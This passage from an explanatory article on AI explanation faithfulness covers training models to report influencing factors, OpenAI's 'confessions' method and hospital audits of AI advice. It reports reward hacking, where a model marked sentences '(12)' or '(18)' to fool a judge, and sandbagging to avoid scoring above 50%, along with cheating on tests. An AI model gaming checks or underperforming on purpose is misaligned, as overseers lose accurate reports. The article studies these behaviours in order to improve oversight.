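By this measure, Cheah and colleagues raised their models' scores from near zero to as much as 0.66, and up to 0.69 on question sets the models hadn't trained on. But training on inserted words did little to make the models mention a user's opinion, and training on opinions didn't make them mention inserted words. Cheah and colleagues also found that models given ordinary training on correct answers learned to say whether a factor had influenced them when asked directly, but still left it out of their explanations. An overseer may therefore get a better answer by asking about a specific factor than by asking generally for reasons.

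Cheah and colleagues could reward accuracy because they had measured whether each factor changed the decision. Rewarding explanations for sounding sensible could make them less accurate. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models what small edit to a text would change their decision about it. Larger models were more often right. But one way of prompting the models, which used rationales as a guide, produced neater edits that better matched people's ideas of what mattered but were less likely to change the decision. A developer who trained a model to satisfy human readers might get more explanations like these. Plunkett and colleagues add that many researchers think it unsafe to train leading models directly on their chains of thought, because the models might learn to deceive.

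### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by leaving the chain of thought alone and asking for a separate report afterwards. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to write a "confession" that lists what a good answer should have done and whether its answer did so. The model is rewarded for an honest confession and keeps any reward it earned for the original answer, even if it cheated.

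Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the automatic tests. Cheating earns more reward on average. In the confession, the model could try to fool the judge again, perhaps also with a 50% chance of success. But it can easily show how it cheated, so if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time, confessing honestly earns more reward on average.

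In one experiment, a model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. As training went on, the judge got worse at catching these failures in the answers. The same judge also graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

After training, models that misbehaved on unfamiliar tests were generally more likely to admit it. The exception was a test in which a model might deliberately answer badly because it had read that a score above 50% would prevent its release. The trained model's confessions got worse on this test. In most of the cases that Barak and colleagues counted as failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't clearly say that it did so to avoid scoring above 50%.

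Confessions may also help more with lying than with confabulation. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess honestly when they had been confused than when they had broken a rule on purpose. A model can't report that a patient's birthday affected its advice if it didn't register the effect. In the researchers' tests, a monitor looking for the influence of hints and biases often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. They see the two as complementary, partly because a confession answers the questions its developers thought to ask, while a chain of thought may reveal a problem nobody had considered. They are describing their own company's method, and they call their comparison an initial attempt.

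### What an overseer can demand now

A hospital that buys an AI system can already ask to rerun cases. Nobody could identify which patients were affected by the drop in bypass operations at the eightieth birthday. With an AI system, the hospital could take a few hundred files, change the patient's age from 79 to 80 in each, and have a list of the patients whose recommendation changed by the end of the day. It could then check whether the system's explanations of those recommendations mentioned age.

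The hospital can rerun cases only if the seller keeps the same version of the system running and stores everything the system received about each patient, including files it fetched itself. Patching, unlike rerunning, requires access to the system's internals, which the developers of leading models such as GPT-4o and Claude don't give to customers. For patching, a hospital would have to rely on the developer's own checks or on an inspector the developer lets in.

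Asking for more explanation can also have drawbacks. Doshi-Velez and colleagues warn that a duty to explain every decision could burden small companies most, and that designers might reject a more accurate system because nobody can reduce its decisions to factors that people understand. They suggest that regulators could require explanations to be faithful in a certain proportion of cases, or only in certain kinds of case. A hospital's contract could similarly require that, when changing a patient's age alters the advice, the explanation mentions age at least 90% of the time. The seller might meet that target through training like Cheah and colleagues', but the hospital should then test other factors too, because the improvement may not extend to them.

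Researchers can still only hope that a model will report an influence that nobody has thought to test. The training experiments mostly used small or older models, and could reward accurate reports only about influences that researchers could already measure in another way.
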